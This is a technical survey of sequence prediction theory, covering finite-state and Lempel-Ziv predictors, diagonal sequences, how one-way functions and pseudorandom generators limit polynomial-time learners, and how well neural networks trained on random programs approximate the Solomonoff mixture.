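The error rate need not converge. Suppose two sources, with Bayes errors of 10% and 40%, alternate in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 bits and so on. At the end of each block, the source that produced it has produced about two thirds of all bits so far. The best possible error rate therefore swings between about 20% and 30% forever, and the master's error rate follows it.

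Independence matters because otherwise one source's output may help predict another's. For example, if one source outputs fair coin tosses and a second repeats each toss, alternating between them gives the source that writes every toss twice. Each source has a Bayes error of 1/2 on its own, but a predictor that uses the repetition errs only 1/4 of the time on the combined sequence.

### Finite-state, Lempel-Ziv and context-tree predictors

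Much of the older theory compares predictors with weaker ones, such as finite-state predictors. A finite-state predictor has a fixed number of internal states, updates its state after each bit, and has a fixed guess, or a fixed probability of guessing 1, for each state. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) defines a sequence's finite-state predictability as the lowest long-run error rate that predictors with any finite number of states can approach on it. The definition applies to every sequence and doesn't assume that a random source produced it.

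They prove that Markov predictors, whose state is simply the last k bits, can approach the same error rate. This is surprising, because a finite-state machine can store a single event forever, while a window of recent bits soon loses it. Their theorem bounds the disadvantage of k-bit contexts against the best machine with S states by

√(ln S / (2(k+1))).

The contexts must be about 3,500 bits long to guarantee a gap of at most 1% from a two-state machine, so the two kinds of predictor match only in the limit.

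A universal predictor for this class can therefore count what followed each context, as long as it slowly lengthens the contexts. Feder and colleagues achieve this with a compression method of Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, which cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that is not already a phrase. For example, it cuts 00101010100 into 0, 01, 010, 1 and 0100. The predictor uses the part of the current phrase read so far as its context, so the contexts grow longer as the phrases do. At the start of the next phrase the context is empty, so the predictor counts how earlier phrases began. Four of the five began with 0, which gives a 0 the probability (4+1)/(5+2) = 5/7.

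Such a predictor must sometimes choose its guesses at random. On 010101…, always guessing the same bit gives 50% errors. A predictor that guesses the majority bit so far, and tosses a coin when the counts are equal, errs 75% of the time on average. The counts are equal before each 0, so it guesses half of the 0s correctly, but after each 0 the majority bit is 0, so it guesses every 1 wrong. Feder and colleagues avoid this by moving gradually from a coin toss to the majority guess as the majority grows. PPM doesn't have to randomize on a stationary ergodic source, because either guess is equally likely to be right when the true probabilities are equal.

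Context-tree weighting lets the context length depend on the recent bits. It might use one bit of context after a 1 but three after a 0. The method averages over all such rules up to a chosen maximum length and predicts nearly as well as the best of them. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, notes that its guarantees for random sources are strong, but that the classes of sources they cover often contain no deterministic sequences except periodic ones.

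Leshem's master also competes with every fixed context-tree predictor, since these are primitive-recursive too. This result does not automatically extend to context trees that grow with the data, where the best tree may change as the sequence gets longer. Leshem leaves that case for later work.

### Where the classes separate

On stationary ergodic sources, even finite-state predictors can get arbitrarily close to the Bayes error with enough states, because long contexts suffice. On some other sequences, general programs predict better than finite-state machines. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii, 2009) gives the binary digits of π as an example. A program can predict them perfectly, but a finite-state machine keeps making errors because it lacks the memory to compute them.

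Finite-state predictors err half the time on the list of all binary words, 0 1 00 01 10 11 000…, because the sequence is normal, meaning that every string of k bits appears in it with frequency 2^(−k). V. N. Agafonov proved that if a finite-state machine selects infinitely many bits of a normal sequence, the selected bits also form a normal sequence. The bits that arrive while a finite-state predictor is in a given state are such a selection, so half of them are zeros and half are ones, and any guess the predictor makes in that state is wrong half the time.

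Leshem extends this to random sequences by flipping each bit of the list of words with probability ε, say 1%. The result is still normal, so every finite-state predictor errs 50% of the time. A primitive-recursive rule that computes the original list errs only 1% of the time, and no computable predictor does better. Equivalently, each bit comes from tossing one of two coins, one giving 1% ones and the other 99%, and the original list determines which coin to toss. Each coin is easy to predict on its own, but a finite-state predictor can't work out which one will be tossed next.

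No primitive-recursive sequence can defeat every primitive-recursive predictor in this way, because the rule that generates the sequence is itself such a predictor. But for each of these predictors, there is a source that outputs the opposite of the predictor's guess with probability 1 − ε. On that source, the predictor errs at rate 1 − ε, while the master errs only at rate ε.

A source that defeats a weak predictor can be quite ordinary. If the predictor repeats the last bit, the source that defeats it usually alternates, and PPM quickly learns this pattern. The source that defeats PPM cannot be stationary and ergodic, since PPM would then reach the Bayes error. It must react to PPM's guesses, which depend on the entire past. Leshem shows that a given predictor errs at rate 1 − ε on uncountably many sequences, but that these sequences form a meagre set and a fair coin produces one of them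 with probability zero. Neither property determines how often such sequences arise in practice, which depends on whether something in the environment responds to the predictor.

### What "in the long run" hides

The theorems for stationary ergodic sources concern limits of averages, and no rate of convergence holds for all such sources. Consider a source that repeats a fixed block of N bits forever, starting at a random place in the block. Its Bayes error is zero, because the past eventually reveals the whole block. But if the block is chosen by fair coin tosses, every predictor makes N/2 errors on average in the first N bits. So for every predictor and every N, there is a stationary ergodic source with zero Bayes error on which the predictor gets at least half of the first N bits wrong on average.

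The same limit applies to M when the block is truly random, but a restricted predictor can be this slow even when the block has a short program. Suppose the block is the first 2^100 bits of PPM's diagonal sequence. Repeating it forever from its first bit gives one possible output of a stationary ergodic source. This output has positive probability, so it is Martin-Löf random for that source, and PPM's error rate on it therefore tends to zero. However, PPM first guesses all 2^100 bits of the block wrong. M makes at most as many errors as the shortest program for the sequence has bits, which might be a few thousand.

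Long contexts also require a lot of data. Dębowski and Steifer bound the extra log loss of the rule with k-bit contexts, compared with the best fixed probabilities for those contexts. After a million bits of data, the bound for k = 10 is about 47,000 bits, or less than 5% of the data. For k = 20, it is about 48 million bits, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the length of the data, and it falls below 1% of the data only after about 7.5 billion bits. The Lempel-Ziv predictor's guarantee improves even more slowly. Its excess error rate over a Markov predictor after n bits shrinks like 1/√(log n), which, ignoring the constant, is 0.22 after a million bits and 0.16 after a trillion.

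A predictor can reach the Bayes error in the limit and still make infinitely many avoidable errors. For example, a predictor that follows PPM but always guesses 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on still reaches the Bayes error, because only 1,000 of the first million positions are squares. David Bailey proved in 1976 that no predictor's forecasts approach the true probabilities at every late step for all stationary ergodic sources, although they can do so on average.

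Some fast predictors do have guarantees for finite data, but for a narrower range of sequences. Kosoy uses a different Lempel-Ziv method, which splits the sequence into phrases, each either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has already occurred. The sequence 010101… has only three phrases: 0, 1 and the rest. The predictor guesses the symbol that most often followed earlier occurrences of the current phrase. If the first n symbols contain z phrases, it makes at most z(log₂ n + 1) errors on them. *Efficient Lempel-Ziv Prediction with the Run-Length BWT* (Avnery, 2026) gives the bound in this form, along with a much faster implementation. For the alternating sequence, this is at most 62 errors in the first million bits.

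The bound is also small for automatic sequences, in which a finite-state machine can compute each symbol from the digits of its position. For these sequences, the number of errors grows at most like (log n)², which is about 400 at a million bits, ignoring the constant factor. But a million coin tosses have about 50,000 phrases, which makes the bound more than a million. The bound is equally uninformative for a sequence that a short program prints but that repeats itself no more than coin tosses do.

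In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) compares two other predictors with bounds of this kind. Both exploit repetitions among evenly spaced symbols, such as every third one. The newer predictor is more efficient but has good bounds for fewer sequences, and Kosoy leaves open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

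## What can a polynomial-time learner achieve if secure cryptography exists?

Every sequence so far that a polynomial-time predictor failed to predict was either truly random or built from that predictor's own guesses. Cryptography relies on a third kind, which a short, fast program generates from a short random key but no known fast method predicts better than chance. If no such method exists, polynomial-time predictors have a limit that does not come from a diagonal argument.

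### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. A program can compute f(x) in polynomial time, but when x is a random string of n bits, every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that toss coins, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives f(x). A chance is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. Multiplying prime numbers is the best-known candidate. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

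A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one. If it stretches 256-bit seeds to a million bits, it has at most 2^256 different outputs, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. The definition in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) requires only that polynomial-time tests can't detect this, meaning that each test accepts the generator's outputs and strings of coin tosses with almost the same probability.

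One-way functions exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. A generator that at least doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function, because anyone who could find seeds from outputs could tell those outputs from coin tosses, almost none of which have a seed. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby gave a long proof of the converse, that any one-way function can be turned into a generator. The generator only needs to output one bit more than its seed, because one can run it repeatedly, each time printing one bit and keeping the rest as the next seed.

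The outputs of a secure generator are also unpredictable to fast algorithms. Suppose a fast predictor guessed the next bit correctly 51% of the time, averaged over seeds and positions. A test could pick a random position, run the predictor on the earlier bits and accept if the guess was right. It would accept the generator's outputs 51% of the time and coin tosses 50% of the time, but by the definition of a secure generator, no fast test can show such a gap.

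Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that, conversely, any successful test yields a predictor. Goldberg and colleagues sketch the proof with hybrid strings that begin with the generator's bits and end with coin tosses. Moving the boundary from the start of the string to the end changes the test's acceptance probability by the test's advantage, so moving it one position changes that probability, on average, by the advantage divided by the number of bits. The test therefore accepts strings with right and wrong next bits at slightly different rates, which a predictor can use to guess the next bit. A test with a 10% advantage on a million bits gives a predictor that is right at least 50.000005% of the time.

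### A 256-bit seed and a million bits

Suppose everyone knows the generator, and someone picks a 256-bit seed uniformly at random and reveals the first million output bits one at a time. A predictor with unlimited time can list all 2^256 seeds, delete those whose output disagrees with the data, and guess the next bit that most of the remaining seeds produce. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds. The true seed is never deleted, so the predictor makes at most 256 errors. It typically makes about 128, because it can do little better than chance until about 256 bits have narrowed the list to one seed.

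The Solomonoff mixture can predict the sequence without being given the generator. If the generator's program has 2,000 bits and its seed has 256, a program of about 2,256 bits prints the whole sequence, and the mixture makes at most about 2,256 errors.

A fast predictor makes about half a million errors on a million bits from a secure generator. On a million coin tosses, any predictor makes fewer than 498,000 errors only about 3 times in 100,000. Counting a fast predictor's errors is itself a fast test, and no fast test can reliably tell the generator's output from coin tosses, so the predictor must make fewer than 498,000 errors about as rarely on the generator's output. By the same reasoning, its log loss is about a million bits, while an equally weighted mixture over the seeds loses at most 256. Forecasting 1/2 for every bit is therefore close to the best a fast predictor can do. Logical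 induction, a later topic, settles on the same forecast for such bits.

Trying the seeds one by one would take more than 10^51 years, even at a billion billion seeds per second. The speed prior's error bound on this sequence is about 2,300, because a short, fast program prints the sequence. But the speed prior's forecasts are slow to compute, and a fast way of computing them would break the generator.

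For a single fixed seed, the predictor fails only temporarily. A polynomial-time predictor may use more steps as the data grow, so after about 2^256 bits it has time to try every seed, and the deadline predictor eventually does so. The limit applies before that point, which covers any amount of data anyone will observe.

A source can make the failure permanent by using longer and longer seeds. Suppose the kth seed has k random bits and the generator stretches it to k³ bits. After 100 seeds, the source has used 5,050 random bits to output 25,502,500 bits. A predictor that knows the generator and has unlimited time makes at most 5,050 errors on this output, or about 0.02%, and its error rate tends to zero. If the generator is secure, the error rate of every polynomial-time predictor tends to 1/2. The theorem that PPM reaches the Bayes error does not apply here, because the source is not stationary.

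### How pseudorandom and diagonal sequences differ

A diagonal sequence defeats the predictor it was built from, but a trivial change to that predictor often removes the problem. The output of a secure generator defeats every fast predictor, even one written after seeing the generator's code. This holds for nearly all seeds, but not every seed, because a predictor that happens to have the right seed built in makes no errors.

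A predictor that is allowed more time than its environment never encounters its own diagonal sequence, but extra time does not give it the same protection against a pseudorandom generator. A secure generator that runs in n² steps must resist predictors that take n^10 or n^100 steps, as long as n is large enough.

Pseudorandom data is also harder to dismiss as contrived. A stream cipher encrypts a message by flipping its bits wherever a generator outputs a 1, so the result looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Encrypted messages make up much of the traffic on computer networks, and nobody designs them with a particular predictor in mind. A predictor that reads this traffic will encounter sequences it cannot learn, even though short, fast programs generate them.

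### Do one-way functions exist?

The diagonal argument is a theorem, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would settle the open question of whether P = NP, which asks if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking whether an input gives f(x) is quick, so if P = NP, inverting f is also quick and no function is one-way.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that secure cryptography exists, because the hard problems might be hard only on rare inputs. Even problems that are hard on typical inputs might be useless for cryptography. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in these respects, and he named this last case Pessiland. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody knows which of the five worlds is ours.

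Breaking an encryption scheme can show that particular functions are not one-way, but others may still be. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. Their attack did not affect the schemes that the US had chosen as standards for this purpose, which rely on other mathematical problems.

Leonid Levin reduced the question of whether one-way functions exist to a single function, which is one-way if any function is. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), by Liu and Pass, roughly describes it as reading the first log₂ n bits of its input as a program, running that program on the remaining n bits, and outputting the result. Any particular program appears in about one input in n, so a method that inverted Levin's function on nearly all inputs would also invert every other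 candidate one-way function. Nobody uses it for encryption, because a 1,000-bit program fits into the first part only when n reaches 2^1,000.

### Extrapolation without one-way functions

If one-way functions do not exist, cryptography suffers, but fast algorithms can extrapolate most of what fast processes produce, as Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990.

Suppose a learner knows the program that turns coin tosses into data, and sees the start of the data but not the tosses. It can predict what comes next by finding tosses that would have produced the same start and rerunning the program with them. To predict with the correct probabilities, it should pick at random from all the equally likely strings of tosses that match. For example, suppose there are eight equally likely strings, four of which produce the opening 10, and three of those four continue with a 1. A learner that picks one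 of the four at random predicts a 1 with the correct probability, 3/4, whereas a learner that always finds the same string always predicts the same bit.

Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if every function that is fast to compute is easy to invert, one can also sample almost evenly from the inputs that produce a given output. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the resulting theorem that this kind of extrapolation is possible for every polynomial-time process if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Because a function may be hard to invert at some input lengths and easy at others, ruling out one-way functions in the usual sense guarantees extrapolation only at infinitely many lengths. Guaranteeing it at all large lengths requires ruling out even functions that are hard to invert only at infinitely many lengths.

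To predict an unknown process, the learner can apply the same idea to a universal computer. A time-limited version of the Solomonoff mixture, Q^t, is the distribution of the output when t random bits are run as a program for t steps. If a sufficiently fast process has a description of s bits, the random bits begin with that description with probability about 2^(−s), so Q^t dominates the process. Producing the output from the random bits takes only about t steps, so if one-way functions do not exist, the learner can invert this computation efficiently. It does so by sampling a program that fits the data, and then uses the program's next output as the prediction.

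The 1990 paper gave no exact theorem about prediction, and it stated without proof that Q^t(x) is easy to estimate for typical x if one-way functions don't exist. Liu and Pass later linked the question to compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that extrapolation is infeasible exactly when K^t is at least slightly hard to compute for random strings. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) then supplied the definitions and proofs missing from the 1990 paper.

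The number of observations follows from dominance. The expected regret of Q^t against the true process is of order s bits in total, so over m observations it averages s/m. Call a prediction accurate to within ε if it gives every possible event a probability within ε of the true one. Then a number of observations of order

s/(ε²δ)

is enough for this accuracy at all but a fraction δ of the positions. For a 1,000-bit process with ε and δ both 10%, that is about a million observations, ignoring the constant factor. In 2006, Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum had needed on the order of s/(ε⁴δ²), which is a billion, and their learner had to know everything about the process except its hidden starting state.

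The method predicts by sampling a next symbol, so it does not always guess the most likely one. If a coin gives 1 with probability 2/3, a sampled prediction matches the next toss with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Sampling many continuations and guessing the most common next symbol raises this to nearly 2/3. Using additions like this, Hirahara and Nanashima show that several other learning problems also become easy on average if one-way functions do not exist.

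### From typical environments to all environments

The 2023 result holds for most environments that a short, fast program might set up, but not for all environments. Suppose each environment contains a secret 1,000-bit key. If a fast program chose the key at random, the learner succeeds for nearly all keys. If the key took a very long computation to find, the learner may need exponential time.

The relevant measure is computational depth,

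−log₂ Q^t(x) − K(x),

which is roughly the number of extra bits that it takes to describe x by a fast program instead of an arbitrarily slow one. The million bits from a 256-bit seed have low depth, since the generator and the seed are a description that is both short and fast. A string has high depth if its only short programs are extremely slow. The learner's running time grows exponentially with the depth of the hidden information. But fast processes rarely produce deep strings, and the chance that the depth exceeds log₂ t by more than k bits is at most about 2^(−k). Low depth means only that a short, fast description exists. Finding it is the task that one-way functions would make infeasible.

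*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) covers every environment but makes a stronger assumption. It assumes that a fast randomized algorithm can estimate the complexity of every n-bit string x, with the estimate always between K(x) and K^t(x) plus a multiple of log n. No such algorithm can exist if one-way functions do. Given the algorithm, a single method predicts every process that runs in time t, using time polynomial in t.

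The new method divides the data into blocks. To predict within a block, it samples programs that take all the earlier blocks as input and whose output begins with the bits of the current block seen so far. This makes the search much easier, because a program only has to match those bits. If there are only 20 of them, even trial and error finds a fitting program after a few million draws.

The method works only if describing the blocks one at a time, each with the help of the earlier ones, takes slightly more bits at most than describing all the data at once. This is provably true when computing time is unlimited, but a secure generator would be a counterexample for fast programs. Once the generator is known, its 256-bit seed is a fast description of its million output bits. If the output is split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits, the first block determines the seed. But if nobody can find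 the seed faster than by trying every possibility, each later block still takes nearly 256 bits to describe, and the total is about 256,000 bits instead of 256. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that if complexity is easy to estimate, the extra length is at most of order log t bits per block.

The table compares the numbers of observations for one-bit symbols, s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 10%, without constants and logarithmic factors.

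| Result | Assumption | Processes predicted | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naor and Rothblum (2006) | No one-way functions | A known process with a hidden starting state | 10^9 |
| Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) | No one-way functions | Unknown processes, on average | 10^6 |
| Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) | Complexity is easy to estimate | Every fast process | 10^14 |
| The same, with the number of observations known in advance | Complexity is easy to estimate | Every fast process | 10^6 |
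| Lower bound for any predictor, however slow | None | Every fast process | 10^5 |

The fourth method needs far less data than the third, but its running time is t raised to a power of order 1/δ, which is polynomial only if δ is fixed.

Another result in the 2025 paper needs no assumption. For next-bit prediction with any fixed accuracy, a source has an efficient predictor exactly when fast programs can compress its output block by block. Hirahara and Nanashima also describe an explicit family of algorithms that contains a predictor for every such source. Each algorithm has its own polynomial time limit, and the user must choose one whose limit is large enough, so the result does not conflict with the diagonal argument against a single best polynomial-time predictor. Hirahara and Nanashima concede that a large hidden constant may make the algorithms too slow in practice.

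### Rules that no fast learner can find

Cryptography also limits learners that only have to label data. One-way functions yield pseudorandom functions, which are families of labelling rules with one rule for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the labels quickly, but without it no fast algorithm can distinguish them from coin tosses, even if it can request the labels of items it chooses. A fast learner that has seen many labelled items will label a new one correctly hardly more than half the time, because doing better would distinguish the labels from coin tosses.

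Goldberg and colleagues rank five kinds of learning by difficulty. The hardest is extrapolating every fast process, and the easiest is labelling items slightly better than chance, on average over both rules and items. Secure cryptography rules out all five if the learner must handle every rule that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. They add that this is consistent with machine learning's practical success, since nobody has shown that practical methods have such general guarantees.

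A learner is more likely to succeed if the rule belongs to a simpler class. The usual measure of a class's richness is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d for which there are d items that the rules in the class can label in all 2^d ways. Threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it is at or above some threshold and 0 otherwise, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Rules that label the numbers in an interval 1 and all others 0 have VC dimension 2, because they can label two numbers in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. When the items are independent draws from one distribution, the learnable classes are exactly those with finite VC dimension.

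### Labelling items that nobody can predict

*Learning with Simulators*, by Voitovych, Shetty, Golowich and Rakhlin, extends this kind of learning from independent items to items from any process that a program can sample in time p(T), where T is the number of items. The items may depend on one another in any way or be pseudorandom. As before, the learner labels them one at a time, sees each true label after its guess, and knows neither the process nor the labelling rule. The rule belongs to a known class of VC dimension d and does not change in response to the items or the guesses.

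The learner only needs a rough idea of which items are likely and never has to predict the next one. It gets this rough idea from what Voitovych and colleagues call a universal samplable distribution. To sample from this distribution, one picks a program at random, with short programs more likely than long ones, and runs it within the time limit on fresh coin tosses. If the true process is a program of K bits that runs within the limit, it is picked with probability about 2^(−(K + 2 log₂ K)), where the logarithmic term accounts for stating the program's length. The distribution therefore gives every sequence of items at least that fraction of the probability that the true process gives it.

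This is dominance again, but with sampling in place of computing probabilities, which is faster because drawing a sample means running only one program. Time-bounded mixtures are slow to compute because the probability of a given string is a sum over all the programs that could print it.

The learner uses the samples in three steps:

- Before the first round, it draws about T sample items from the universal distribution.
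- It lists all the ways in which rules of the class can label these items and turns each labelling into a candidate rule. There are at most about T^d labellings.
- It then predicts with a weighted vote of the candidates, lowering the weight of each one that errs.

Threshold rules can label 1,000 sample items in at most 1,001 ways, one for each gap between neighbouring items and one for each of the two ends. One candidate threshold lies in the same gap as the true one, so it is wrong only on new items that fall into this gap. Under the universal distribution, about one new item in a thousand does. Under the true process, new items can fall there more often, but by dominance at most 2^(K + 2 log₂ K) times as often, where K is the length of the shortest program that samples the process within the time limit.

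The true rule makes no errors, so the learner's regret is its number of errors. Its expected value is at most a constant times

d log T + d·2^(K + 2 log₂ K).

Only the first term grows with T, and it grows slowly, so the share of wrong labels tends to zero. The regret is o(T), meaning it becomes negligible compared with T. The running time is polynomial in T^d and p(T).

For threshold rules, the second term is about 400 million if the process has a 20-bit program and about 10^34 if it has a 100-bit program. The bound is uninformative until the number of rounds exceeds this term.

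If secure generators exist, no fast learner can achieve a bound with a polynomial in K in place of the exponential term. Suppose the process locates the threshold by repeated halving. The first item is 1/2, the second is 1/4 or 3/4 depending on which side of 1/2 the threshold lies, and so on. Each label reveals one more binary digit of the threshold. If the digits come from coin tosses, every learner gets about half of the labels wrong, but the program for the process must contain all T digits. If they come from a generator with a 256-bit seed, the process has a fast program of a few thousand bits. Each item reveals only the earlier digits, so a fast learner still gets about half of the labels wrong for as long as the generator stays secure. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound is then far larger than T.

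Voitovych and colleagues note that an algorithm whose running time is exponential in T avoids this problem, with regret of order d log T + dK. For threshold rules, a 100-bit process and a million rounds, this is about 120 errors, ignoring constants.

The algorithm also relies on a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits given labels. This is easy for thresholds. For pseudorandom functions it would amount to finding the key, which is one reason the theorem does not break cryptography. Another is the factor T^d in the running time. A class with 256-bit keys contains at most 2^256 rules, so its VC dimension is at most 256, and T^256 steps are infeasible if the dimension is close to 256. Voitovych and colleagues prove that, for some classes, any learner that relies on samples and such a subroutine needs running time exponential in d.

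### Sampling the future from the past

The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the class. If the labels follow some other fixed rule, the learner can instead aim to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. With independent items, this is possible, though learning is slower. Here it can be impossible, because for any learner that draws a finite number of samples, even from the true process itself, some process and labelling rule make its regret against the best threshold grow in proportion to T.

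Both this obstacle and the exponential term would disappear if the learner could sample continuations of the items it has already seen. In each round, the learner would sample possible future items, give them random labels, and choose its guess so that its regret stays small whichever label comes. *Learning with Simulators* proves that the regret is then at most of order

√(dT(1 + D)),

even if the true rule is not in the class. D measures how far the simulated process is from the true one, as the expected log-loss regret in bits. For the universal distribution, D is at most K + 2 log₂ K, up to a constant. The table gives the bounds for threshold rules, a 100-bit process and a million rounds, again without constants.

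| Learner | Bound on regret | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only, fast | 10^34 | Polynomial |
| Samples only, slow | 120 | Exponential in T |
| Sampled continuations | 10,700 | Polynomial, not counting the sampling |

An error bound of 10,700 is about 1% of the rounds. But sampling a continuation from the universal distribution is the extrapolation problem that Impagliazzo and Levin posed, and it is infeasible if one-way functions exist. One can draw a fresh sample by running a random program, but to continue a given history one has to find a program that would have produced it.

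For some narrower families of processes, sampling continuations is feasible whether or not one-way functions exist. In one such family, each state is an unknown matrix times the previous state, plus random noise. A mixture over all such matrices is easy to update on the observed states, and Voitovych and colleagues obtain a fast learner whose regret grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the system does not blow up. This bound holds however slowly the influence of past states fades. They prove a similar result for Glauber dynamics, a physics model of a network of on-off sites in which one randomly chosen site is updated at a time, with probabilities that depend on the other sites. In both cases, the learner can label well even when the data are insufficient to estimate the system's parameters accurately.

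## How much of the guarantee survives approximation?

Defenders of the Solomonoff mixture usually concede that nobody can run it, but treat it as an ideal that real methods approach as they get more time and memory. Sterkenburg compares this defence to the branch of epistemology that describes perfectly rational believers in order to find norms that people can at least approximate. The defence works only if a predictor close to the ideal keeps some of its benefits. No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, so a computable approximation must lose part of the guarantee, and how much it loses depends on what "close" means.

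### Capping the programs

The most direct approximation limits everything in the definition that could be infinite. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, consider only programs of at most L bits and stop each one after s steps or once it has printed n symbols. The capped mixture is the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs whose output begins with x. This sum is computable and rises towards M(x) as the three limits grow.

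With fixed limits, most long strings get probability zero. The 2,097,151 programs of up to 20 bits each print only one output, so together they cover at most 0.2% of the 30-bit strings. On any other string, the capped mixture's log loss eventually becomes infinite. Giving half of the total weight to a fair coin fixes this and adds at most 1 bit to the log loss on the strings the programs cover.

Sampling from the capped mixture is much faster than summing over about 2^L programs for every prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the share of samples that begin with x converges to the capped mixture's probability for x. Counting samples doesn't help with long strings, though, because a particular 100-bit string may never turn up twice. The researchers therefore train a neural network on the samples, hoping it will also predict well on strings it has not seen.

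### Networks trained on random programs

Such a network gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and training adjusts its internal numbers to lower its log loss on the samples. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on samples from a mixture is the mixture itself. A perfectly trained network large enough to represent the mixture would therefore make the same predictions without running any programs. Training would take a lot of computing time, but each prediction afterwards would take little.

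In the 2024 experiments, the programs used a minimal language with seven instructions. They ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences, and larger networks predicted better. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the programs that generated the test sequences to calculate an upper bound on the exact mixture's log loss. All the networks had an average log loss below this bound. The bound is loose because many programs can print the same output, so a loss below it doesn't show that a network is close to the mixture.

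An approximation can be tested more sharply when the exact mixture is computable. For random sources whose context length varies, that mixture is context-tree weighting. After training on such sources, the largest transformer, the type of network used in large language models, matched it almost exactly. But on sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers did badly, and an LSTM, an older type of network, did best. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the mixture's universality.

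*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) generates training data by passing random strings through several randomly chosen neural networks instead of running random programs. Sampling from a class of programs in this way gives a mixture that dominates every member of the class. Without training on real data, the models predicted six simple test sets better than chance, and larger models did better. On some sets, they beat a predictor based on counts of what had followed the last few symbols before.

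*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing programs for training a neural network. One uses a fixed distribution that favours short programs, and the other uses a second network that learns to propose the programs most useful for training the first. With the fixed distribution, predictions of text, images and music improved much more slowly as computing power grew than they did with the second network, and the models showed little ability to pick up a task from examples. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

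A distribution can include every program and still rarely produce the patterns a user cares about. The fixed distribution favours short programs, but few of these are interesting. In a sample of 164 million programs drawn from it, Cowsik and colleagues found some that print arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that print Fibonacci numbers or a geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The learned generator had produced all of these by its 512th round of training.

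### A small gap on average

In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue that language models trained on large and varied data also approximate Bayesian prediction. They leave open how much of the theory holds when training is imperfect, as it always is. Li and Teng address this question with theorems about predictors that are close to a mixture.

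Log loss measures how close a predictor ρ is to the mixture ξ. Suppose an environment is drawn with probability equal to its weight in ξ and produces a sequence. On average over such sequences, ρ has a higher total log loss than ξ, and ρ is within η of ξ if the difference is at most η bits. Training lowers this difference, so η is what remains when training stops.

Li and Teng prove that in every environment μ with weight w(μ), the squared gaps between ρ's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most about

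1.1 × [log₂(1/w(μ)) + η/w(μ)].

With the universal weights, which are about 2^(−K), this is of order

K(μ) + η·2^K(μ).

The first term is the exact mixture's own bound. The second is needed because η is the excess averaged over all environments, and the whole excess might fall on one of them. If that environment supplies only a millionth of the sequences, an average excess of 0.01 bits allows an excess of 10,000 bits in that environment.

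| Complexity K of the environment | First term | Second term if η = 0.01 | η at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 20 | 10,500 | 0.00002 |
| 30 | 30 | 11 million | 3 × 10^−8 |
| 100 | 100 | 10^28 | 8 × 10^−29 |

Halving η extends the guarantee to environments only one bit more complex. A predictor within 0.01 of the mixture keeps roughly the original guarantee in environments with a complexity of up to about 10 bits, and hardly any environment of interest is that simple.

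For a computable predictor, η must also grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. If it stayed finite, the bound would make the total error finite in every computable environment, but the predictor never stops making errors in the environment that prints its diagonal sequence. For such predictors, the theorems therefore apply only up to a chosen length, with η counted up to that length. The diagonal sequence by itself requires only very slow growth in η, because its weight is tiny.

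### Rare beginnings

Li and Teng show that no better bound of this kind is possible, so the second term is not the result of a wasteful proof. Their example uses an environment that outputs a fixed sequence z, and an initial segment y of z to which the mixture gives a small probability q. The predictor ρ copies the mixture except on the N bits after y, where it gives each bit a probability of 1/2 as long as the data continue to follow z.

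Replacing the mixture's forecast with 1/2 raises expected log loss by at most 1 bit. When the mixture generates the data, each of the N changed forecasts is used with probability at most q, so the total increase is at most qN bits. A predictor whose expected log loss is within η bits of the mixture's can therefore have about η/q changed forecasts. In the environment that prints z, however, y always occurs, and each changed forecast adds 1/2 to the sum of squared gaps.

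If η = 0.01 and q = 2^(−20), ρ can treat 10,485 bits as coin tosses, for a total error of at least 5,242. If the environment's weight is also 2^(−20), a slightly tighter version of the upper bound gives about 7,900. So in this case the worst possible error is known to within a factor of two.

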